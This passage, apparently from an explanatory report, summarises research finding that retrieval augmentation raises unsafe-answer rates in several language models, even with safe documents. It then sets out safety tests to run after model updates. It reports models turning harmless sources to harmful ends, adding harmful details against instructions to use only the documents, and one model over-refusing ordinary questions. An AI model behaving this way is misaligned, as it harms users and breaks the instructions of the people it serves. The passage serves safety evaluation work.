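Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers. In the table, a set of paragraphs counts as harmful if at least one of the five contains a harmful answer to the question:

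| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained any, so most of the increase occurred when the documents were safe. With retrieval, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of all questions. Removing every harmful document would lower that rate only to about 7.9%.

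An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a document about how to counter climate change denial into a misleading speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful details from its own memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to summarising sources because it mostly consists of questions without documents.

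The prompts with documents included an instruction to answer from them, which may be part of the reason the models refused less often. Telling the model to use its own knowledge as well made almost no difference. A single document was enough to change some models' behaviour, and more documents generally led to more unsafe answers.

Gemma-7B's low rate with safe documents is misleading, because the model seemed safer partly because it was bad at using the documents. It refused 22.2% of ordinary questions when given relevant documents, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

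This test is closer to real use than the training experiments are, because many retrieval systems work this way and the copy of Wikipedia was newer than some of the models' training data. But the harmful questions were not about recent events, and nothing in the results suggests that newer documents have a different effect from older ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. Researchers have since built a benchmark for this problem, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026).

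### Tests to run after an update

After any update, a developer needs to repeat the same harmful and harmless requests, because a lower attack success rate may only mean that the model refuses more requests in general, including harmless ones. Some requests should concern things newer than the old cutoff, such as a recent drug or new software, which the old safety examples could not have covered. Li and Lee's results are a reason to test in several languages, because the English figures alone would not have shown the rise in toxic output.

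A developer who repeatedly trains a finished assistant needs to compare each version with the original release as well as the previous version. If each of twelve monthly updates reduced the refusal rate by 2% of its previous value, no single update would look alarming, but the final refusal rate would be only 0.98¹², or about 78%, of the original.

After updating the base model, the developer has to finish all the post-training before testing refusals, because Lu and colleagues' models looked alike after supervised fine-tuning and began to differ only during the next stage. Repeating the post-training with different random seeds shows how much of a change in refusals is ordinary variation between runs. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer can also fine-tune a copy on a harmless task and retest it, since the difference between Maini and colleagues' models became clear after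 this kind of fine-tuning.

A model retrained from scratch needs a full safety evaluation, because every earlier result describes a different set of weights. A retrieval system has to be tested with the search system, instructions and number of documents used in practice. The test should also include ordinary questions, to show whether the model refuses because it cannot use the documents it has been given. The operator has to check both the documents and the answers for harmful content.

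Small tests can miss real changes. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts, its true attack success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A model with Llama-3-8B's rate of 0.3% would usually give at most one harmful answer in such a test, and so would a model with twice that rate.
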